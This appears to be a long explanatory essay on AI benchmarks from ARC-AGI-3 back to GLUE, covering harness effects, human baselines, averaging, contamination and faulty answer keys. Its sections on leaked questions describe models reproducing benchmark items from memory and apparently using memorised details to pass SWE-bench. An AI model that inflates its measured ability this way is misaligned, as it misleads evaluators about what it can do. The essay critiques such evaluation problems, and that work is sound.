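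The foundation had first used a stricter standard. At the launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it compared machines with the second-best of the ten players, and the top model scored 0.37%. After the foundation switched to the median in April, the best score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If every game had five levels, a machine could score about 0.5% by completing only the first level, at human speed, in four of the 55 games used for testing.

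Scores then rose quickly. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter essay by Alberto, gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. But ARC Prize published a second score for GPT-6 Astra that month, 99.9%.

### Why the harness mattered so much

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It sends the model each new screen, passes the model's chosen action to the game, and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so it can use earlier information from the game only if the harness sends it again.

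The foundation originally wanted as little harness as possible, because people can build their own solutions into one. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness after studying three public games. On a variant of another game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on yet another the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The 97.1% evidently depended heavily on strategies the researchers had supplied, which did not work in every game.

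OpenAI's complaint was about memory. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported much better results for GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings of OpenAI's own interface. One kept the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and the other condensed old parts of the conversation instead of cutting them off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%, compared with 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. That is nearly a fivefold increase, not the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may not come from the same games.

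Chollet replied that harnesses designed for the benchmark were off limits, but general settings available to every customer were fair, provided that testers reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and condensing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for different amounts of reasoning, with costs rounded to the nearest $1,000:

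| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra did better on the lowest setting than it did in the Standard harness on the highest. Its main difficulty in the Standard harness was therefore probably remembering what it had worked out about the games, rather than working it out. It had to compress everything useful into notes, and it invented a shorthand for them. One single-line note recorded the turn, the player's position and the direction the player was facing. If a note left out something important, the model had to find it out again, which took more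 actions and cost more money.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's comparable score, from the Standard harness, is 62.7%, still eight times Sol's.

The Standard harness is better for ranking models because it treats every developer's model alike. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. A drawback of the adapter is that ARC Prize can't see the reasoning it preserves.

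With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, so it learned the games from less experience than people needed. The comparison leaves out thinking between actions, which does not affect the score, and the price of running the model. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while human players received about $13 per attempt and another $5 if they succeeded.

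### Practice for the third version

Researchers can check for special preparation by giving a model a similar test that its developers have not seen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports such a check on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize credited the model's 30.2% score on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning. But Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

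Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. A single private benchmark is limited evidence, and ARC-AGI-3 might test different abilities. The same question arises for GPT-6 Astra, released later still. However, ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for than the grid puzzles, because its private games use mechanics that the public ones mostly lack. Astra solved almost all of the private games, so any preparation must have taught it something that carries over to games with different rules. That would be a kind of general learning, though perhaps only within short games on coloured grids.

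### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. This puts more weight on learning than the usual definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a system could beat an educated adult at tasks that need a lot of knowledge and still do badly on ARC puzzles. It also warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

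The ARC Prize Foundation also said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system was AGI. It repeated this in September, when some industry leaders were suggesting that AGI had arrived. The foundation called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation. But the games are small and self-contained, each has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, while someone starting a business or a research project has none of these advantages.

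Chollet had urged similar caution in 2019. Researchers still have little evidence about what ARC scores predict. The foundation says that gains on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 signalled the arrival of useful coding agents between late 2024 and late 2025. But models were improving at many things then, so scores on almost any difficult test would have risen.

Each version has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months, while a model using the adapter reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. The first two lost their value partly because models saturated them and partly because the foundation suspected that models had practised on similar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 can still distinguish between models in the Standard harness.

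ARC Prize is considering how its next tests could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better one. Case and Danger already associate open-ended innovation with the name ARC-AGI-4. Open-ended innovation will be harder to score because the foundation can't check an invention against an answer grid or count the moves a typical person needed to reach it.

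## Benchmark averages against human scores, 2018–2023

ARC was meant to isolate one ability, learning an unfamiliar rule. Other researchers tested for generality by giving a machine many different tasks, averaging its scores, and comparing the average with the score of a group of people. By 2023 AI companies were using such comparisons to announce that their models had reached human level.

### The common task method

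These averages grew out of a much narrower kind of test, DARPA's Common Task Framework. As the statistician Donoho describes it, competitors trained their programs on public data, and a referee then ran every entry on hidden examples and reported the score automatically.

Funders wanted such a system because they had lacked a good way to tell whether their money was achieving anything. Koch and Peterson recount in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) that DARPA had given a few leading laboratories millions of dollars a year for decades, with few conditions. In the 1980s its managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and judged it partly by how nervous the speakers looked. Then expert systems disappointed their investors, and much of the funding disappeared.

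In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Each team's program would transcribe a recording it had not been given before, and the most accurate would win the grant. Every team had to share its methods. The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. A statistical model from the company BBN Technologies narrowly beat a Carnegie Mellon University program that used hand-written rules. The next year, with five more teams competing, BBN's model won easily. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled the dispute.

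One researcher complained that the tests were like being back in first grade, but money was scarce and people took part. They also found the method useful because leaderboards, which list the best scores so far, made it easy to see which ideas worked. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), based on interviews with language researchers, adds that their field had grown too large for people to follow its progress through personal contacts.

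In exchange, researchers gave up some control over what they studied. Koch and Peterson describe how the contests turned theorists of the mind into engineers working on specific tasks. A high score on one shared task was no better a sign of general intelligence than winning at chess, but an average over many tasks looked more promising.

### The general factor and IQ tests for machines

Psychologists already had a reason to average test scores. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that a person's score on any test depends partly on a common factor, *g*, and partly on abilities specific to that test. Averaging scores across many tests lets the specific parts cancel out.

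If every pair of tests has the same correlation $r$, the correlation between *g* and the average of $n$ tests is

$$\sqrt{\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}}$$

If each pair of tests correlates at $r$ = 0.3, a single test correlates with *g* at only 0.55. An average of nine tests reaches 0.89, and an average of 57 reaches 0.98. A broad test can therefore measure general ability well even if each of its parts measures it badly. But this works only if the parts share a common factor, which psychologists had shown for people but not for machines.

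Some researchers gave machines human intelligence tests. In the 1960s Thomas Evans, a student at MIT, wrote a program that solved geometric analogies of the kind "A is to B as C is to what?" In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of under 1,000 lines that scored about as well as an average person on several IQ tests. It contained separate methods for common types of question, such as number series, and could do nothing else. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later argued that IQ tests designed for people were unsuitable for machines. Sanghi and Dowe's program was good evidence for this. It also showed that average scores can mislead, since a programmer could cover a whole test by writing one trick for each type of question.

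### Why breadth looked convincing

A larger and more varied collection of tasks makes it much harder for a program to score well using tricks that suit only one task. A trick that works for spotting favourable film reviews is unlikely to help with physics questions. If the answers are hidden, nobody can copy them into the program. An average such as 87 is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with.

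The argument also fits a common view of intelligence as the ability to achieve a range of goals in different environments. An article in The Conversation on alternatives to the Turing test takes this view and concludes that the best way to follow the progress of general-purpose systems is to test them on a variety of tasks. Broad tests also avoided two weaknesses of the Turing test, its need for judges and its requirement that a machine pretend to be human.

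The case for testing general intelligence by comparing benchmark averages with human scores was reasonable, but it depended on the assumptions that the tasks were varied enough to represent those left out and that the human scores were a fair standard.

### GLUE

The General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE, appeared in April 2018. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to encourage models that could handle language in general, because most models then were built for one task and did badly outside it. It combined nine existing sets of English questions. Among other things, a model had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a film review was favourable, whether two questions meant the same, and whether one sentence followed from another. The smallest task had 634 training examples and the largest 393,000. Wang and colleagues hoped the small tasks would favour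 models that could reuse what they had learned elsewhere.

The overall score was the plain average of the nine task scores. Where a task had two measures of success, the website averaged those first.

At first, GLUE had no human score for its main tasks. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, supplied one by hiring workers online. Each worker practised on 20 examples of a task and had to score at least 65% to continue. Five workers then answered each of up to 500 test questions per task, and the majority answer counted. The human average was 87.1, against 83.9 for the best model on 24 May 2019.

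The figure of 87.1 is the score for the majority answers of five workers, not the score of an average person. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. In practice people tend to make the same mistakes, so voting raises accuracy by less.

Other features of the comparison favoured the machines. The model BERT had trained on 364,000 examples to judge whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. It was right 89.3% of the time, while the workers were right 80.4% of the time. Nangia and Bowman could not find simple instructions that matched the official answers, so BERT may have scored higher partly by learning the habits of whoever wrote those answers. When they limited BERT to 500 training examples per task, its GLUE average fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

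By early July, about 15 months after GLUE's release, a model had passed the human score with an average of 88.4, though it was ahead of people on only four of the nine tasks. The best score on GLUE's version of the Winograd schemas had risen from 65.1% to 90.4% after researchers found a way to generate extra practice sentences. That improvement was worth 2.8 points on the average, more than twice the model's 1.3-point lead over people.

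### SuperGLUE

To replace the GLUE benchmark with *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) asked other researchers for harder tasks and received about 30 proposals. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but existing models could not, so they tested the candidates on both people and BERT. They rejected tasks that people found too hard without long training and tasks on which BERT already did well. They weighted the eight remaining tasks equally because they had no fair way to decide which mattered more.

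People averaged 89.8 on SuperGLUE, and the best BERT model averaged 71.5. This 18-point gap was partly a result of how the designers chose the tasks. They looked for tasks on which people beat the models of 2019, which are not necessarily the tasks that need the most intelligence.

Microsoft's DeBERTa reached the human score on SuperGLUE on 29 December 2020, about 19 months after the benchmark's release. The table uses the scores in *DeBERTa* (2020) and shows the average for tasks with two measures.

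| Task | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Answering yes/no questions about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| Judging whether a writer is committed to a claim | 97.4 | 96.1 |
| Choosing the likelier cause or effect | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| Answering questions that draw on several sentences | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| Filling in a missing name in a news story | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 93.6 | 93.2 |
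| Judging whether a word has the same meaning twice | 80.0 | 76.4 |
| Winograd schemas | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| **Average** | **89.8** | **89.9** |

DeBERTa scored lower than people on five of the eight tasks but made up for it on the other three, mainly with a 9-point lead on questions that draw on several sentences. Without that task, people would have had the higher average, 93.1 to 91.9. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* rightly warned that beating the human average did not mean beating people on every task.

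A lead of 0.1 points was too small to be meaningful. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that the human scores came from about 100 test questions per task, with each answer decided by a majority vote of five workers. A score of 90% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points. If all eight human scores came from samples of that size, their average would have a margin of error of about 2 points.

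The method of averaging can matter too. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) used the geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores, and included two diagnostic tests that the official average leaves out. This put people back ahead of a combination of several DeBERTa models, by 88.7 to 87.6. On the eight official tasks alone, DeBERTa still leads by geometric mean, 89.9 to 89.1.

The rules did not require one model to do all the tasks, which mattered more for a claim about generality. Wang and colleagues themselves fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task. A high average could therefore come from separately specialized models that shared only their initial training.

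### MMLU

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) proposed the MMLU benchmark, which removed this weakness by testing models with no examples or only a few in the prompt, so that the same model had to answer everything. They thought models' rapid success on GLUE and SuperGLUE showed that those tests were missing something, since models were still clearly worse than people at understanding language as a whole.

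MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice questions for university and medical licensing exams. One question describes a patient with low blood calcium after thyroid surgery and asks which damaged blood vessel is the cause. Each question has four answers to choose from, so random guessing scores about 25%.

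Hendrycks and colleagues found that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8%, which happens to equal the human average on SuperGLUE. For this estimate they used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile in each subject, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exam, and made "an educated guess" where they had no such figure.

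| Date | Test-taker | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Mechanical Turk workers | 34.5% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| December 2021 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 60.0% |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 67.6% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | 90.0% |
| – | Estimated expert level | 89.8% |

GPT-3 therefore outscored the Mechanical Turk workers on the day the test came out, though few people would have called it their equal overall. It scored 69% on US foreign policy but only 26% on college chemistry. It could state that multiplication comes before addition and parentheses before both, yet it answered 3 for (1 + 1) × 2. The workers' low score may partly reflect their effort or schooling, but it mostly reflects the content of the test, which covers subjects that people have to study.

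The expert level on MMLU was hard to reach because it combines the knowledge of strong candidates in 57 subjects. Probably no single person could match it. A machine could therefore be better than nearly everyone at MMLU as a whole and still be worse than a good specialist in each subject.

Progress was faster than forecasters had expected. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that they had predicted a best score of 63.4% for June 2023. Chinchilla exceeded that score 15 months early, and GPT-4 exceeded it by 23 points, also before June 2023.

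In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. For this result, Gemini wrote out 32 chains of reasoning for each question and gave the most common answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise it gave the answer it would have given without sampling. With the usual prompt of five examples, it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. Using several attempts is legitimate, but the margin over the experts was 0.2 points, and part of the expert figure was a guess.

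### BIG-bench and AGIEval

BIG-bench, released in 2022, was broader still, with 204 tasks contributed by some 450 researchers at 132 institutions. The tasks ranged from chess problems to guessing a film from a string of emoji. The organisers paid human raters to attempt the tasks, let them search the web, and reported both the average rater's score and the best rater's. Google's PaLM, given five examples per task, soon beat the average rater's overall score on a selection of 58 tasks, though the best raters still scored much higher.

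PaLM's average again hid many tasks on which people did better. Later in 2022, researchers collected 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average rater, and called them BIG-Bench Hard. When they prompted models to reason step by step, OpenAI's Codex beat the average rater on 17 of the 23. The new prompts revealed abilities that earlier tests had missed, so an average could understate a model's abilities as well as exaggerate them.

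The raters also differed from the people in earlier comparisons. The "average human" score on BIG-bench was the average for people the organisers had hired, who were neither a random sample of the public nor specialists in each subject.

In 2023 researchers at Microsoft released AGIEval, a benchmark of questions from exams written for people, including the SAT, the LSAT (the US law school entrance test), China's college entrance exam, and mathematics competitions. The human scores came from people who had taken the exams, which was an improvement on hiring online workers. GPT-4 beat the average candidate on the SAT, the LSAT and the competitions, and got 95% on the SAT's mathematics section.

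### The bar exam

OpenAI had made a similar comparison when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* claimed human-level performance on most of a long list of professional and academic exams. The best-known result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile. GPT-3.5 had scored 213, at about the 10th.

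The improvement was striking because GPT-3.5 had recently failed the multiple-choice questions, the easier part of the exam. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022) found that it did much better than guessing on them but fell short of a passing score. The full exam also includes essays, for which a model must write its own answers.

A percentile depends on who else took the exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Martínez points out that GPT-4's score comes close to the 90th percentile only when compared with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them were retaking it after failing in July, and these repeat takers score much lower than candidates in general. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups, including one made up only of people who passed.

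| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | – |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez had to estimate the figures for first-time candidates and for successful ones from official data, using several statistical assumptions. Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, who first analysed GPT-4's bar exam results, reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But his basic objection is sound, because a group that includes many people who have already failed the exam is a poor stand-in for lawyers.

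The correction changes GPT-4's rank but not its score. Katz and Bommarito reported a score of 297, and Arizona, which has a high threshold, requires 273, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. GPT-4 therefore still passed comfortably. Compared with people who passed, however, it was about average overall and near the bottom on the essays, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's written work.

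## Why benchmark averages lost their authority, 2018–2026

Martínez had questioned the human comparison group, and other researchers found that the machines' scores could also mislead. Some of the first strong evidence came in March 2018, a month before GLUE appeared, and concerned what would become GLUE's largest task.

### Right answers from the wrong clues

In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves the matter open. Researchers created the datasets SNLI and MultiNLI by giving online workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind. GLUE later included MultiNLI.

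In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple program to judge whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another without seeing the other sentence. The program should have done no better than always giving the most common answer, which would have scored about 35%, but it was right 67% of the time on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

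The program succeeded because the workers wrote each type of sentence in habitual ways. To write a false sentence, they often used "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" was also a sign of a false sentence, probably because many of the premises described photographs of dogs. When a sentence had to be possibly true, workers tended to add a reason or purpose, which made it longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example of a true sentence changed dogs in a field to animals outdoors, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of a true sentence.

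Gururangan and colleagues then divided SNLI's test questions into easy ones, which the program had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best model they tested scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The 72.7% probably understates the model's ability, because the clues in the hard questions tend to point to the wrong answer. But the model clearly owed part of its overall score to clues.

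In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen looked for another shortcut, which is to answer "true" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples fit this rule and only 261 break it. The rule fails when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". The researchers generated HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which this rule or a narrower version of it gives the wrong answer half the time.

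BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another. It scored 0% on HANS pairs that only swapped two people, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The four models tested on HANS mostly scored below 10% on pairs where shared words wrongly suggested that the first sentence implied the second, although guessing would have given 50%.

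BERT did well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to its training data. It could therefore learn to distinguish entailment from word overlap, but training on MultiNLI had hardly required it to. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the sentence patterns in HANS, since BERT still failed on some kinds of sentence that the researchers left out of the extra training.

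Better-designed questions reduced the problem but did not end it. Programs that saw only the hypothesis did poorly on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), for which workers wrote questions to fool a particular model. But *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues to the answer in hypotheses written by language models, and clues learned from one model's sentences also worked on another's.

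### Leaked questions

Contamination also inflates scores, and researchers can check for it by writing new questions that closely match the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) for GSM8k, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models.

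The researchers took care to make the new problems as hard as the old ones. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones.

The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems word for word also tended to have larger drops. Contamination had inflated Phi-2's score, but even with a 6% drop, it solved over half of the new problems.

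The leading developers may have filtered their data better. Zhang and colleagues doubted this because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop in score, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. They thought strong models learn to solve such problems even if they have seen the test.

Competitions supply new questions every year. *MathArena* (2025) compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a US school mathematics contest. Many models did 10–20% better on the older edition than expected from their 2025 results, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, did about 40% better.

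New questions can't reveal every kind of contamination, because a model may have trained on reworded test questions that help it with old and new ones alike. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data, which the model's developers publish in full. They looked for items worded differently from a test question that nevertheless taught the model how to solve it. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the questions in a harder set from the contest site CodeForces. Developers' usual filters removed at most 6.5% of these items.

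The MBPP figure sounds worse than it is. One exercise asks for a function to flatten a nested list. Any large collection of code will contain such a function, and learning it is part of learning to program. The training experiments are more worrying. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. It didn't improve on a similar test made by other people. This suggests that the model learned something specific to MuSR, but Olmo 3 did so badly on the other test that a small improvement might not have shown.

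By late 2026, researchers also had direct evidence that test questions had leaked into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which are language models before the further training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the test's next questions and answers in order, copying even a typing error in the original. Across many runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz.

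The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmark entries, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh because it takes away points for leaked questions that a model might have solved without having seen them. If ERNIE could have earned about 70% of its lost points that way, it would still come first. An outsider can't tell how many it could have earned, so its original average is of little use.

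### Wrong answer keys

Benchmarks also contain mistakes. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Some questions have the wrong official answer, or more than one right answer. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. In virology, the worst subject, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty.

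When 6.49% of questions are faulty, small differences between top scores are hard to interpret. Gemini Ultra beat the estimated expert level by 0.2 points, about one thirtieth of that share. In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorised the official answers, though a badly worded question can still have an obvious intended answer.

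The errors also changed rankings, though some large changes in rank reflected small differences in score. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first when Gema and colleagues removed the faulty questions, but it had been only three points behind the leaders before. Only 43 sound questions remained, so a single answer separated first place from fifth.

Wrong answer keys and contamination can together make a high score suspicious. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix real faults in open-source software, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported on a new audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently.

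At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems turned out to have serious faults. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the instructions. Other tests checked for unrequested features.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A perfect programmer who failed all of them would score about 84%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a detail that the hidden tests required and that came from the software's later release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better recall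 instead of better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and the research organisation Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, addressing errors in 42% of them. Few people can check such problems, so errors are easier to miss than in a school maths test.

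### Which humans?

The human score is often less reliable than the machine's. On HANS, workers recruited online averaged 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. A model that scored 85% would have beaten the workers but lost to the linguists. McCoy and colleagues reported both figures and showed that the workers made about as many mistakes when the shortcut was right as when it was wrong. The workers were evidently not using the shortcut, so a model with the same total score would not necessarily have understood the sentences as well as they did.

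In 2023 Simone Tedeschi and colleagues pointed out that SuperGLUE's human samples were small. They also complained that benchmark papers often say little about who the human test-takers were or what they were paid. Pay matters because people who earn a few cents per answer have good reason to hurry. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines, found many of the same weaknesses, and published a checklist for future ones. Good baselines are expensive, however, especially for harder tests, which fewer people can take.

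### What an average hides

Even accurate scores lose information when researchers average them. Suppose one system scores 99, 99, 99 and 23 on four tests, and another scores 80 on all four. Both average 80, but the second is fairly good at everything, while the first is excellent at three things and poor at the fourth. That weakness matters a great deal for a claim about AGI.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes the fourth root:

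$$\sqrt[4]{99 \times 99 \times 99 \times 23} \approx 69$$

The second system's geometric mean is still 80, so it now ranks higher. But a system that scores 69 on everything would also have a geometric mean of 69, so a single number can't show where a system is weak.

The choice of tests also affects the average. If the designers added six more tests like the first three, and the first system scored 99 on each, its ordinary average would rise from 80 to 91 even though the system had not improved. A benchmark with 57 subjects has the same problem if most of them test factual recall.

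### Why human exams transfer badly

Exams work for people partly because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually follow a client's story, notice that a document is missing, and remember the case next week, so examiners don't need to test those abilities. A machine's score may not predict untested abilities in the same way. For example, BERT's MultiNLI score did not predict whether it could tell who had called whom.

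Practice weakens the prediction further. The College Board says 20 hours of practice raises a person's SAT score by 115 points. Roitblat points out that language models have had far more practice material than anyone could study in that time, and concludes that human intelligence tests have no validity for machines. This goes too far if it means the scores are worthless, since a model that passes a law exam can at least answer many legal questions. But claiming that it has a lawyer's other abilities requires separate evidence.

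The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2023 that it was almost impossible to say how general a model's understanding was without knowing what it had been trained on. He added that beating untrained people with the help of memorised data might show very little.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues had made a broader objection in their 2021 paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, a character from Sesame Street, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world, but whose rooms hold rather arbitrary collections. Raji and colleagues thought benchmarks such as GLUE and ImageNet were similar, because their tasks reflected what the designers happened to choose or could easily obtain. On this view, adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't make it a test of general ability.

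This paper appeared after machines had passed the human average on SuperGLUE but before GPT-4's exam results and Gemini's MMLU claim, so its objection was not a reaction to either. The problem persisted. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review of 445 articles by Andrew Bean and colleagues, found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, readers can't tell whether a narrow lead is more than chance.

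Hawkins (*Improving AGI Evaluation*, 2025) argues that researchers want AGI to do whole jobs but test it on small, separate tasks. One of his alternatives is to train a model only on text from before a discovery, give it the references the discoverer used, and see whether it can produce equivalent work. His example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin. This would prevent the model from recalling the answer, but someone would have to train a powerful model specially for the test and keep all later text out of its training data.

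### How long the harder tests lasted

Researchers responded to high scores by writing harder questions. The table shows how long it took models to reach the human score or, for FrontierMath, the ceiling.

| Benchmark | Released | Reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | July 2019 | 15 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | December 2020 | 19 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | December 2023 | 39 months |
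| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months |

MMLU lasted longer than either of its predecessors, so these lifespans have not become steadily shorter. The difficulty of the benchmarks has changed far more than their lifespans. Most English speakers could answer GLUE's questions, whereas professional mathematicians wrote the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, as short research projects. Models still got through Tier 4 slightly faster than they got through GLUE.

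The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems. The original set had 50 problems, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But the corrections can't explain much of the difference, because even if errors had made 42% of the original problems unsolvable, a perfect system would still have scored 58%.

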